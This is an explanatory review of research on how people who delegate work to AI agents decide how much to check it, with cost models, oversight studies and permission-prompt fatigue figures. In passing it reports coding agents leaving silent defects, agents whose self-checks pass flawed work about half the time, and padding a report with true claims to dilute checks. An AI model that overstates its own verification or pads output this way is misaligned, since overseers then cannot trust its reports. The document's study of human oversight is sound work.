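# How users scale verification effort to stakes and expected error rates

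## What it means to match checking to risk

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a job by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, running code or sending messages. The person who delegated the job gets back work that may contain mistakes, and has to decide how closely to check it before using it. Researchers in human–computer interaction, economics and software engineering study how people divide their limited checking time, and whether they spend it where mistakes are likely and serious.

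Suppose a manager at a small company asks an agent to shortlist restaurants for a team dinner, prepare a spreadsheet of quarterly figures for a board meeting, and pay a supplier $18,000. She has thirty minutes to check all three jobs.

The *stakes* of each job are what she loses if the output is wrong and she uses it. If a restaurant turns out to be closed on Mondays, she has to make some phone calls, say $20 worth of trouble. A wrong margin in front of the board might cost $2,000 in rework and bad decisions, and a payment to the wrong account could cost the full $18,000. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on what it means for AI to save time, Lijo (2026) similarly contrasts a wrong figure in a board memo with a wrong color on a slide, and declines to assign a single cost to both.

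The *error rate*, written q, is the share of outputs of a given kind that contain an error that matters. Suppose q is 20% for restaurant shortlists (opening hours online are often stale), 10% for spreadsheets and 0.5% for payments. The average loss from accepting the work unread is the error rate times the stakes, which comes to $4 for a shortlist, $200 for a spreadsheet and $90 for a payment. The payment has the highest stakes, but the spreadsheet has the largest expected loss. The shortlist has the smallest expected loss, even though the agent gets it wrong most often.

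The manager cannot see q, so she acts on a *believed error rate*, which she may put at 1% if the last ten spreadsheets looked fine. Over-trust means believing the rate is lower than it is. Her *checking effort* is the time, lookups, tests or reading she uses to find out whether an output is right. An *escaped error* is one that is still in the work when she accepts and uses it. If 10% of spreadsheets contain an error and her checks find 30% of those errors, 7% of spreadsheets go to the board with a mistake.

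*Overreliance* means accepting an AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behavior, distinct from the attitude of trust, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, however much they trust it. The paper's examples include lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Skipping the check was a poor decision there, since looking up a case is quick. By this definition, the manager also overrelies each time she misses a closed restaurant, but at $4 a shortlist, skipping the check may have been sensible. A count of overreliance can therefore include reasonable decisions.

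### Three separate questions

The question of whether people match their checking to the risk includes three narrower questions: whether they check more when more is at stake, whether they check more where the agent is actually wrong more often, and whether the checking finds the errors.

Say the manager spends two minutes on the shortlist, eight on the spreadsheet and twenty on the payment. Her effort rises with the stakes. Now look inside the spreadsheet. The agent copied one tab from the accounting system, where it slips up about 1% of the time, and typed the other from scanned invoices, where it slips up 9% of the time. A mistake on either tab would hurt her equally, and she gives each four minutes, so her effort does not follow the error rate. (The two tabs make a fairer test than the payment and the shortlist. Those differ in stakes and in error rate at once, and an observer could not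 tell which she was responding to.)

As for the payment, she carefully reads the invoice lines, the amount and the due date but never compares the account number with the one on file. If the agent got that number wrong, she will miss the error despite her twenty minutes of checking. A colleague who checked only the account number would catch it in thirty seconds.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose a made-up disease in virtual creatures, with an AI recommending a diagnosis. Participants who stood to lose a bigger bonus, and who read that the disease was life-threatening, took longer to decide but also accepted more of the wrong recommendations. This is one small experiment with an invented task, but a researcher who had measured only time would have wrongly concluded that higher stakes improved checking.

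### How researchers measure checking

Time is the easiest thing to record. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six, leaving the two wrong figures in. Judged by time alone, the second analyst did better, at least until someone else finds the errors.

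The time people spend on a task gives some indication of how much they checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. On some tasks the agent left a *silent defect*, an error that produces no visible failure and passes the checks supplied. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap is presumably time spent on the repair, so it overstates the difference in checking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish catches from misses. But people spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because reading and thinking leave no keystrokes.

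Lookups, such as clicks on a cited source, are a closer measure of what a person examined, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking them. But a click doesn't show why the person looked. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of an interface for checking web agents' answers afterwards, describes participants who used the evidence pages mainly to confirm that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without much thought about whether those actions were correct.

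The number of tests a person runs is also a poor measure of whether their checking matches the risk. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across 71 tasks with a silent defect, people did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 and fixed the defect in 28.

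It also matters who wrote the test. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. An agent's own report that it has checked its work is weaker still. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents that work through a computer's command line checked their own work almost every time. When a check reported an error, there was one in about 93% of cases, but when a check found no errors, the work was correct only about half the time.

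Counting the errors people catch measures what matters, but it requires someone who already knows where the errors are. Researchers either plant them or, as Lijo proposes, audit the finished work without knowing how the worker produced it. The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. In the coding study, it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Researchers also need to measure *underreliance*, the rejection of correct output, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance, though several others measured similar things with different metrics. Both measures assume that an output is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues object that a long text can be partly right, and that a user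 may keep some of it, rewrite some and dispute the rest over several turns.

Another method is to ask people about their checking. *Alignment Debt* (2025), for instance, measured whether survey respondents said they verify AI output and how many sources they said they consult when they do. Self-reports are easy to collect and cover everyday use that lab studies don't capture, but they are poor evidence that the work is right. Among 43 tasks on which Dissanayake's participants failed to fix a silent defect, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who felt more thorough than usual had generally spent longer and were more likely to have caught the defect. But people who gave high ratings across the board were not reliably more thorough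 than those who gave low ones, which limits what surveys can show, since they mostly compare people with each other.

### Why equal checking is not the ideal

Splitting the half hour evenly, with ten minutes per job, would be a poor use of the manager's time. Ten minutes on the shortlist would save her at most $4 on average. She can check for the payment's one serious failure in a minute by comparing account numbers, and the other nine minutes would add little. The spreadsheet has $200 of expected loss spread over many cells, so the time saved on the other two jobs would be better spent there. The even split is an example of *misallocated scrutiny*, in which effort goes where it prevents little loss while larger expected losses go unchecked. Some output is not worth checking at all, because below a certain error rate the check costs more than it saves.

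Uniform checking also seems to tire people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

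These numbers call for caution because Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, and because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The 97% figure proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. The contrast with plans doesn't show good judgment by itself either, since people can reject a plan merely because they prefer a different one. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the command was just as dangerous late in the session and people had stopped reading.

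### What changes when the AI acts

In an *advice task*, an AI recommends something, such as a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer, and nothing happens until a person decides. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how agents, by contrast, run code, manage files and work across several applications with less human oversight, which leaves more room for them to misread what the user wanted.

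An agent that takes more steps has more chances to make a mistake. If it takes twenty steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of its finished jobs will contain a mistake, assuming mistakes are independent and go uncorrected. This is a rough guide, because agents do correct some of their own mistakes. It is also hard to tell from the final answer which step went wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used a web-browsing agent to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three arrived at the right figure. In a follow-up study, people who accepted a wrong answer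 often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

Actions also differ in whether they can be undone. The manager can check the restaurants any time before dinner, but she has to check the payment before the agent sends it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using the company's models were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An AI model classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from tests. Still, if the true share is anywhere near that low, a person could stop and check every irreversible action without having to approve the rest. The figure doesn't measure how much harm each action could do, though, and one bad payment can matter more than many harmless file edits.

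Finally, users often have not watched the agent work. Participants in the aquarium study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, then come back and review. They returned to a long log of text and screenshots, and one said that after missing the moment it was hard to go back. Anthropic's usage data also show less human involvement in complex tasks, with some involvement visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

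Many experiments on checking nevertheless use advice tasks. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the person keeps the final decision; 20 of the 22 relied on lay participants, and 7 used a simulated AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook for people who run such systems, acknowledges that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long stretches. In 20 of the 22 advice studies, participants also answered the question themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation, so they had their own answer to compare it against. The manager gave that up when she delegated the spreadsheet. Such experiments can show whether people slow down when more is at stake, but they are a weaker guide to whether she would find a wrong assumption fourteen steps back in work she never saw.

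## How much checking an output deserves

A check is worth making if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a check takes a known amount of time and always finds the error if there is one. It pays whenever the error rate times the loss avoided is greater than the cost of checking. Written as a threshold, that is

q > cost of the check ÷ loss avoided

If the manager's time is worth $1 a minute, spending ten minutes checking the restaurant shortlist, with $20 at stake, would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than half its shortlists wrong, and it gets 20% wrong. Comparing account numbers on the $18,000 payment takes one minute, which is worthwhile if the agent gets the number wrong more than once in 18,000 payments.

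### The all-or-nothing rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming applied this rule to parts arriving at a factory, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of his examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair once installed, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, and with 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting $17.76 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the threshold was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so the store should have checked them all. The best choice is to check every item or none, because the items look alike beforehand and there is no reason to check one but not another.

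Deming assumed that a bad part always makes the finished product fail its final test, so the factory eventually finds every defect and pays only for the repair. An AI agent's work often gets no final test. A wrong profit margin can stay in the board slides until someone acts on it, and the loss is then much larger than the cost of correcting a spreadsheet cell.

Deming's rule also assumes that checking catches every error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for reviewers who miss some. Review is worth its cost when it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. The manager's spreadsheet checks lower the rate from 10% to 7%. With $2,000 at stake, that saves $60 on average, so she should spend at most an hour on them. If her checks caught every error, they would save $200 on average.

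### When each extra minute finds less

In practice a person chooses how long to check, and the first few minutes usually find more than the last few. Lijo models this by treating checking as a search. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ = 5 minutes, five minutes of checking find 63% of errors, ten find 86% and twenty find 98%. The person doesn't get worse at looking. The later minutes find less because the error, if there was one, has probably turned up already.

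The curve comes from the theory of search, which Koopman (1957) set out in a series of papers after first writing it up in a confidential report for the US Navy. It describes someone who looks steadily and has no better idea than before where the target is. (Rational-inattention models start elsewhere, with a price on information instead of on minutes.)

Lijo counts everything in minutes. Repairing an error the person finds takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, so c = 600 means a mistake that takes ten hours to undo. Leaving out the time to write the request and wait for the agent, which checking does not change, the expected total is

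V + q·s(V)·R + q·(1 − s(V))·c

The three parts are the time spent checking, the average cost of repairs and the average cost of escaped errors. Finding an error saves c − R, because the person still has to fix it. After V minutes of checking, one more minute therefore saves on average

(q(c − R)/κ) · e^(−V/κ)

minutes, and it is worth continuing as long as this is more than one. If the very first minute saves less than a minute, the person should not check at all. Setting V to zero and the saving to one gives the checking threshold:

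q† = κ/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the saving from an extra minute falls to exactly one at

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

Here is what the formula gives for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, with κ = 5 and R = 10.

| Cost of an escaped error (c) | Threshold (q†) | Best checking time | Errors that escape | Expected total if unchecked | Expected total with best checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10% | 0 minutes | 10% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
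| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 60 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.08% | 24 minutes | 0.08% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes |

At c = 60, one output in ten is wrong. This error rate is exactly at the threshold where checking stops being worthwhile, so it makes sense to accept every output.

Raising the stakes of a mistake tenfold, from 600 to 6,000 minutes, only doubles the best checking time. Checking time grows with the logarithm of the stakes, so every tenfold increase adds about 2.3κ minutes, or 11.5 here. It also grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so doubling that rate adds about three and a half minutes, whether from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%. Someone who spends twice as long checking a job with ten times as much at stake may therefore look careless but still be spending the best amount of time under the model.

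The best checking time can also be longer than the job itself. If the manager could do a job well by hand in twenty minutes, there is no point in delegating it and then checking the result for twenty-four. Lijo makes a related point with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Those tasks take an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an output takes 109, so even an AI that answered instantly and perfectly could make the work at most 3.7 times faster if someone reviewed every output.

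### What a better AI changes

If c stays at 600 minutes and the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the best checking time falls from about 16 minutes to about 4. The share of outputs with an escaped error stays at 0.85%.

The person stops checking when the chance of a remaining error has dropped to q†, wherever it started. If an AI makes a tenth of the errors and she still checks its work, she reaches q† sooner and spends the time saved on something else, so the finished work is no cleaner. Once the error rate falls below 0.85%, she doesn't check at all, and only then do further improvements in the AI reduce the number of mistakes that get through.

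Equal improvements in accuracy can also save very different amounts of checking time. With 6,000 minutes at stake, an AI that is right 90% of the time needs 24 minutes of checking. That falls to 12 minutes at 99% accuracy and about one minute at 99.9%. The step from 99% to 99.9% saves about as much time as the step from 90% to 99%, though it is a tenth of the size in percentage points.

Making outputs easier to check reduces escaped errors. If links to the sources cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, then at a 10% error rate and c = 600, the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to 8, and escaped errors fall by half, to 0.42%. At a 1% error rate, the best checking time instead rises from less than one minute to about two, because a check that was barely worth making is now clearly worth making.

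*The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that whether a regulated firm can use a tool depends more on how much effort checking takes than on how often the tool makes errors. Pulling fields out of a document is a good use because checking a field takes much less effort than finding it. In work that is mostly judgement, checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding, so a tool whose every output needs review saves little work.

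An agent that writes more can make its work harder to check without making more mistakes. Suppose a report contains one false claim and a manager checks four claims at random. She misses the false one 80% of the time if the report has 20 claims, and 96% of the time if it has 100. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calls this true-claim padding. It models how much confidence a passed partial check deserves, based on the length of the text, the number of claims checked and how thinly the errors are spread.

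### The cost of over-trust

Now suppose the person doesn't know the error rate and believes it is m times lower than it really is. If q = 10%, c = 600 and she thinks the rate is 1%, she over-trusts the outputs by a factor of ten (m = 10). She checks for less than a minute instead of twelve minutes, and 8.5% of her outputs contain an error she missed, instead of 0.85%.

She saves 11.5 minutes of checking on each output and loses 45 minutes, on average, to the additional errors. The net loss is 33.5 minutes. Lijo's general formula for it, when both the true rate and the believed rate are high enough to justify some checking, is

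κ(m − 1 − ln m)

Over-trust by a factor m produces a net loss of κ(m − 1 − ln m), which depends on neither the stakes nor the error rate. A user who checks the right amount always leaves an expected loss of κ, because errors escape at a rate of κ/(c − R) and each escape loses c − R more than a repair would have. When the stakes are higher, this user checks for longer, which exactly offsets the larger loss from each escaped error. Over-trust raises the expected loss from κ to mκ but saves κ ln m minutes of checking.

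Small misjudgements lose little time. Over-trusting by a factor of two loses a minute and a half per output. Under-trust also loses less than over-trust. Someone who thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses 7 minutes, while someone who thinks it is ten times lower loses 33.5. This is because extra checking wastes a limited amount of time, while the loss from missed errors grows in proportion to m.

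If over-trust lowers a person's estimate of the error rate below the threshold, they stop checking and the formula changes. When the true rate is 5%, someone who believes it is 0.5% loses about 16 minutes per output, the same as someone who believes it is zero, because neither checks anything.

The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo also proves a weaker result for any curve. If a person is minimising expected cost, believing the error rate is lower never makes them check more or let fewer errors through. Lijo tested this only on AI reviewers, so it remains a prediction for people.

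### Sharing a fixed amount of time

The manager had thirty minutes for three jobs. Most people who check an agent's work have a similar limit, so spending more time on one output leaves less for the others.

Suppose two jobs both have κ = 5 and R = 10. Job A goes wrong 2% of the time, and an escaped error loses 6,000 minutes. Job B goes wrong 20% of the time, and an escaped error loses 60 minutes. With no limit on total checking time, the best checking times are 15.9 minutes for A and 3.5 minutes for B, a total of 19.4 minutes.

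With only 15 minutes, each minute should go where it saves the most time. Checking A initially saves about 24 minutes per minute spent, and checking B initially saves 2. A should therefore get all the time until its rate drops to 2, after 12.4 minutes. The remaining 2.6 minutes should be split equally, so A gets 13.7 minutes and B gets 1.3, each 2.2 minutes less than it would get with no time limit. With only 10 minutes, A should get all of the time.

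Search planners use the same procedure. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes it as gradually lowering the rate of return the planner will accept, so that effort always goes where the return is currently highest.

The next table compares ways of dividing the 15 minutes. The last column gives the expected loss that more checking could still have prevented.

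| Division | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Preventable loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 13.7 | 1.3 | 15.4 minutes |
| Everything on A | 15 | 0 | 16.0 minutes |
| Equal | 7.5 | 7.5 | 29.0 minutes |
| Everything on B | 0 | 15 | 120.3 minutes |

Someone who checks only the job that goes wrong most often does terribly. Ignoring B entirely is about half a minute worse than the best division, so prioritizing the jobs correctly matters far more than dividing the minutes exactly. This helps because nobody knows q and c as precisely as the formula requires.

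Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same threshold and the same logarithmic rule from a model of a team with a queue of work. In the model, a minute of the reviewer's time is worth more as the queue grows, because each minute of review delays everything behind it. The threshold rises in proportion to that value. In the example with two jobs, a minute is worth about 1.5 minutes of later work under the 15-minute limit, so B's threshold rises from 10% to 15%, still below its 20% error rate. Under the 10-minute limit, a minute is worth 3.2 minutes of later work, so B's threshold rises to 32% and B goes unchecked.

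People who check less when they are busy may therefore be using their time well, but the team can still end up with a lot of bad work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common and each needs more review, so the queue lengthens. The reviewer then checks only drafts with at least a 33% chance of error, up from 11%, and so lets more doubtful drafts through just when there are more of them. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real team. Still, a manager who sees checking decline when the workload rises could do more by adding reviewers than by telling the existing ones to concentrate.

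Two other papers look at how to divide limited checking time, though neither studies how people do it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend not only on risk but also on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. For example, it makes little sense to send a doubtful medical claim to someone who can't look it up. But on the paper's benchmark, when reviewers could look at 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone reduced exposure to wrong answers almost as much as ranking that also considered the reviewer's options. Considering those options helped on a second measure, under assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

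Maji (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, applied the idea to testing agents before release. Using 824 recorded trials of airline customer-service scenarios, Maji compared an equal division of tests with a method that favours scenarios where failure is likely and high-impact. With 50 trials to allocate, the targeted method found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a tester with perfect foresight would have found, while equal testing found 25%. The advantage shrank as the number of trials grew. Similarly, in the two-job example, the best division saves 25 minutes more than an equal one when there are 5 minutes to spend, and 3 minutes more when there are 30.

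### What the model leaves out

Lijo's formulas assume that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs work, that the person checking never raises a false alarm, and that she decides in advance how long to check. They also assume she cares only about the average cost. A small company that could not survive losing $18,000 should check the payment longer than the average loss would justify.

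Deciding in advance makes little difference. If she instead stops as soon as she finds the error, the escape rate at c = 600 is no longer constant, but it stays between 0.60% and 0.84% for error rates from 2% to 30%. Oddly, slightly more errors now escape with the better AI.

The shape of the search curve matters more. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) noted that the exponential curve is fairly realistic for many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere. Lijo tried curves on which errors turn up mostly early or mostly late. The logarithmic rule failed on both kinds of curve, and the escape rate no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. Over-trust still never made the work slower or better.

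Checking an agent's work seems especially likely to depart from the exponential curve, because the person often has to work out what the agent did before she can find anything wrong with it. Suppose this takes ten minutes, after which the search goes as before, with κ = 5 and c = 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 3.8%, instead of 0.85%. The best plan jumps from no checking just below 3.8% to seventeen and a half minutes just above it. The fixed startup time therefore brings the graded rule close to Deming's all-or-nothing rule. A quick glance is never worthwhile, since it ends before the person has understood enough to find an error.

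The assumption that enough checking will find any error is also doubtful, as the manager's check of the payment showed. Bartolucci and Vivo's general model includes some errors that no amount of review removes. Those errors undermine the claim that a better AI doesn't produce cleaner work. Suppose a reviewer cannot notice 30% of the errors. At c = 600, errors escape review in 6.8% of outputs from an AI with a 20% error rate, and in 1.4% of outputs from an AI with a 2% error rate. The reviewer could not have found most of the errors in the 6.8%, and only a better AI or a different kind of check would remove them.

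The formulas require a value for c, which depends on who notices the error, when they notice it, and what they have done by then. A rough guess is still useful because the best checking time depends on the logarithm of c. Being wrong about c by a factor of two changes that time by about three and a half minutes.

### How many clean results before checking can stop

If the error rate is below the threshold q†, the person should stop checking. But she can only learn the error rate by checking, and a run of checks that find no errors is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems.

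If the true error rate is q, the chance that k outputs in a row are all correct is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q†, a user needs a run of correct outputs long enough that it would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate were q† or higher. That takes roughly 3/q† outputs, all thoroughly checked and all correct. In the example with c = 600, Lijo puts the number at 352. It is about 3,600 with 6,000 minutes at stake and 29 with 60 minutes.

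The manager who relaxed after ten good spreadsheets had very little evidence that checking less was safe. At the same level of confidence, ten clean results are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

The 95% is a convention, unrelated to her costs. Someone who only wants to minimise the average loss could stop sooner. If she starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, her estimate of the average rate falls below 0.85% after about 116 clean results. That is still far more than most people would check before trusting an agent with a job, and when the stakes are high, a job that comes up once a month can't realistically supply enough results.

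The count also applies only to one kind of task and one version of the agent. A good record on data copied from the accounting system doesn't justify trusting the agent with scanned invoices, and a new model behind the same interface may behave differently on both. The count also assumes that each audit would have caught any error present. SPC for Excel warns that Deming's rule holds only while the supplier's error rate stays stable, so a firm that stops inspecting still has to sample now and then, and the same applies to an agent's outputs.

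### When someone else bears the loss

In Lijo's model, the worker considers the full loss from a missed error, even though it often falls on someone else. Suppose the company loses 600 minutes to a mistake, but the employee who let it through loses only the equivalent of 60, in embarrassment and some rework. At a 10% error rate, the company would want her to check for twelve minutes, but based on her own losses she should not check at all.

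*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker chooses what share of her tasks to hand to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the results. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. She weighs her reward for success, her loss from failure and her effort. Her employer gains more from success, loses more from failure and bears only part of her effort. The worker has no biases and knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

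In the paper's running example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. Success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, whose payoff also falls by 0.3 points for each point of effort she spends. If a task takes her 2 points of effort by hand, she delegates it, because she saves those 2 points and loses only 1.4 from the lower success rate. The employer loses 2.6 points from the lower success rate and gains 0.6 from her saved effort, a net loss of 2.

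Checking could recover some of this. Suppose her most thorough check would find 23% of the AI's errors. It would take 1 point of effort and bring her only 0.7 points of benefit, and no lighter check is worth the effort to her either. So she accepts the AI's work unread, even though her employer would gain 1.2 points from the thorough check.

Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in behaviour. A faster worker might need only 1 point of effort to do a task by hand. Delegating without checking isn't worth it for her, so whether she delegates depends on how well she can check. If her most thorough check would find 41% of errors, she does every task by hand, but at 42% she delegates every task and puts about three-quarters of her maximum effort into checking. She delegates all or none because each delegated task brings her the same gain or loss.

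Because she is slightly better at checking, the success rate falls from 75% to about 74%, which leaves the employer slightly worse off. A more accurate AI can cause a larger loss. If the AI's accuracy improves from 65% to 70%, a fast worker whose best check finds only 23% of errors stops doing the work herself and delegates it unchecked, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues vary their assumptions to see which results still hold. If delegating more of the work creates increasing difficulties, such as fitting the AI into a routine, some workers delegate only part of it and the jump becomes a gradual change. Overestimating the AI makes things worse, as do tight time limits, which rule out both manual work and careful checking and so leave only unchecked delegation. The conflict with the employer remains in every version, so training people to judge the AI's accuracy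 correctly would not remove it.

Changing the incentives may help. If the employer pays the slower worker 0.2 points per unit of checking effort, she starts to check, though she finds only about 5% of the errors. The employer must also be able to observe her effort, and time alone is a poor measure of it. Competition may supply the incentive when the seller of an AI service does the checking. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) describes a theoretical market in which sellers check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, because customers who get a wrong answer leave.

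Huang and colleagues' model has little data behind it so far. They fit it to 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, and present this as an illustration. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases, and the AI did so in 37%. The clinician working with the AI did so in 39%. Using the model, the researchers estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The recorded times were longer with the AI than without it, and the researchers had to subtract estimated data-entry time to work out how long checking took. They also left out cases in which the clinician overruled the AI when it was right, a mistake that workers in their model never make.

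## Models in which attention is the scarce resource

The search model measures the manager's checking effort in minutes. *Rational inattention*, a family of economic models, measures it by how much information she gets. She can learn anything about an output, as precisely as she likes, but greater certainty takes more effort. She chooses the check whose benefit most exceeds the effort it takes.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the economist Christopher Sims's 2003 model of limited attention. In this model, a person can take in only a fixed amount of information and uses it where it improves decisions most. Because the limit is fixed, doubling every reward doesn't change accuracy. Later versions let people take in as much information as they want but subtract λ (lambda) from their payoff for each unit, so higher stakes can lead them to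 learn more.

The usual measure of information is *mutual information*, the average amount by which a check reduces a person's uncertainty. A question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of uncertainty. A report with a 10% chance of being wrong carries only 0.47 bits, because she can already guess the answer fairly well. A check that settles the matter provides all 0.47 bits, and twenty minutes of reading that leaves her exactly as unsure as before provides none. (The formulas below use natural logarithms, which make the unit about 1.44 bits.)

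### When to accept or reject without reading

Suppose an agent writes a routine sales report for a manager. Accepting a wrong report costs her c = $300. Rejecting a correct one costs her r = $100, because she redoes work that was fine. If she can't check the reports, she should accept them as long as fewer than r/(r + c), or 25%, are wrong.

Now let her buy information at λ = $100 a unit. Her checks sort the reports into a pile she accepts and a pile she rejects. Let a be the share of accepted reports that are wrong, and b the share of rejected reports that are wrong. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, give a condition that the best check must satisfy when information has this price. Applied to the two piles, it becomes

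a/b = e^(−c/λ) = x

(1 − b)/(1 − a) = e^(−r/λ) = y

Solving these two equations gives

a = x(1 − y)/(1 − xy)

b = (1 − y)/(1 − xy)

With c/λ = 3 and r/λ = 1, a is about 3.2% and b about 64%. The two piles together must contain the errors she started with, so she checks only if the starting error rate lies between a and b. If she believes that fewer than 3.2% of reports are wrong, no check is worth the attention it takes, and she accepts them all unread. Above 64%, she rejects them all unread. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt) derives equivalent cut-offs for any yes-or-no decision with two unequal losses. In the model in *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 2017), investors similarly gather no information when conditions are very bad and invest blindly when conditions are very good.

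| Cost of accepting a wrong report (c) | Price of information (λ) | Accept unread below | Reject unread above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $100 | 3.2% | 64% |
| $600 | $100 | 0.16% | 63% |
| $300 | $200 | 10.2% | 46% |

The last row could describe a busy afternoon, when attention is scarcer and the threshold for checking rises, as it does in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model.

If λ is $100 and 10% of reports are wrong, the manager accepts 89% of all reports, and 3.2% of the accepted ones are wrong. About a third of the 11% she rejects are correct. If the agent gets worse and 30% of its reports are wrong, she accepts only 56%, but still 3.2% of those are wrong. The search model gives a similar result, except that the searcher repairs the errors she finds and uses all the work, while the manager rejects some correct reports along with the wrong ones.

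Higher stakes reduce missed errors far more in this model than in the search model. Doubling the stakes roughly halves the share of errors that escape in the search model, but here it cuts that share by a factor of twenty, from 3.2% to 0.16%, and the manager needs only about two-thirds more information. Confirming something she already thinks is very likely adds little mutual information, so it takes little attention in this model. In the search model, she has to spend time on clean drafts too. Real checking is more like the search model in this respect, since a spreadsheet with no errors takes at least as long to read as one with an error.

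### Does attention rise with the reward?

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, showed how to test the general theory without knowing how much effort attention takes. If people choose their attention well, they could not raise their total winnings by swapping the attention they gave to two different problems. In the simplest experiments, this means only that accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. Their participants passed this test in simple cases.

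Dean and Neligh showed 52 people a screen of 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point gave a one-percentage-point chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points, which is about a quarter fewer mistakes.

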